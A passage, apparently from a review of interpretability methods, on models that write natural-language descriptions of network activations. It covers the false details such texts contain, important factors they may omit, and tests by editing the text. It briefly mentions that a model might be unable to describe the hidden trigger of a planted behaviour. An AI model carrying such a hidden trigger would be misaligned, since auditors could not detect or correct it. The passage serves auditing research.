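Free text removes the most obvious limit of a part list, because a sentence can mention water, glare or a relation between two parts even if nobody listed them beforehand. It also seems to avoid machine-only synonyms, where a word means something to a model that it doesn't mean to people. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the texts, reordered their points or translated them into French, the second model could still rebuild the activity almost as well. The information was therefore mostly in the text's ordinary meaning and not in a private code.

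But the texts often contain false details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one text named a source that the passage never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific ones, and claims that recurred at several points in the passage were more likely to be true. Longer training didn't reduce the rate of false claims.

The training objective may partly explain this, because it rewards texts that help to rebuild the activity, whether or not they are true. Deleting false claims related to the passage harmed the reconstruction more than deleting unrelated false claims. A false detail can evidently still help the second model to approximate the activity.

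The same objective could also let a text leave out something important. If the method were applied to the duck classifier and ducks nearly always appeared on water, the second model could restore the activity for water from the words "a duck" alone. The first model could then omit the water with little penalty, even though the classifier depends on it. An auditor would most need to know about this kind of omission, but nobody has tested for it with an image classifier.

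The method also partly explains the texts' familiar tone. Before the main training, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues taught the first model to write using summaries from another Claude model, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. Hewitt and colleagues' worry about familiar names applies here too, since fluent English can make a network's concepts seem more human than they are. Some information may also be impossible to put into words. For example, a model might be unable to describe the hidden trigger for a planted behaviour, even if other tools could detect it.

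A related tool from Anthropic reads out single words instead of sentences. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, partly by filtering out spurious words. The filter makes the output easier to read, but an auditor would want to know whether it also removes odd-looking words that are correct.

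Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the texts to form hypotheses and then testing them by other means. One test is to edit the text. When Claude was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit in the text to a mouse, rebuilt the activity from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activity. Claude switched to the new rhyme about half the time. Such a test can confirm that something in the text matters to the model, but it can't reveal what the text omits. An auditor can at least see that water is missing from a list of five parts, but if a paragraph about the duck doesn't mention water, the auditor can't tell whether the network ignored the water or the text left it out.
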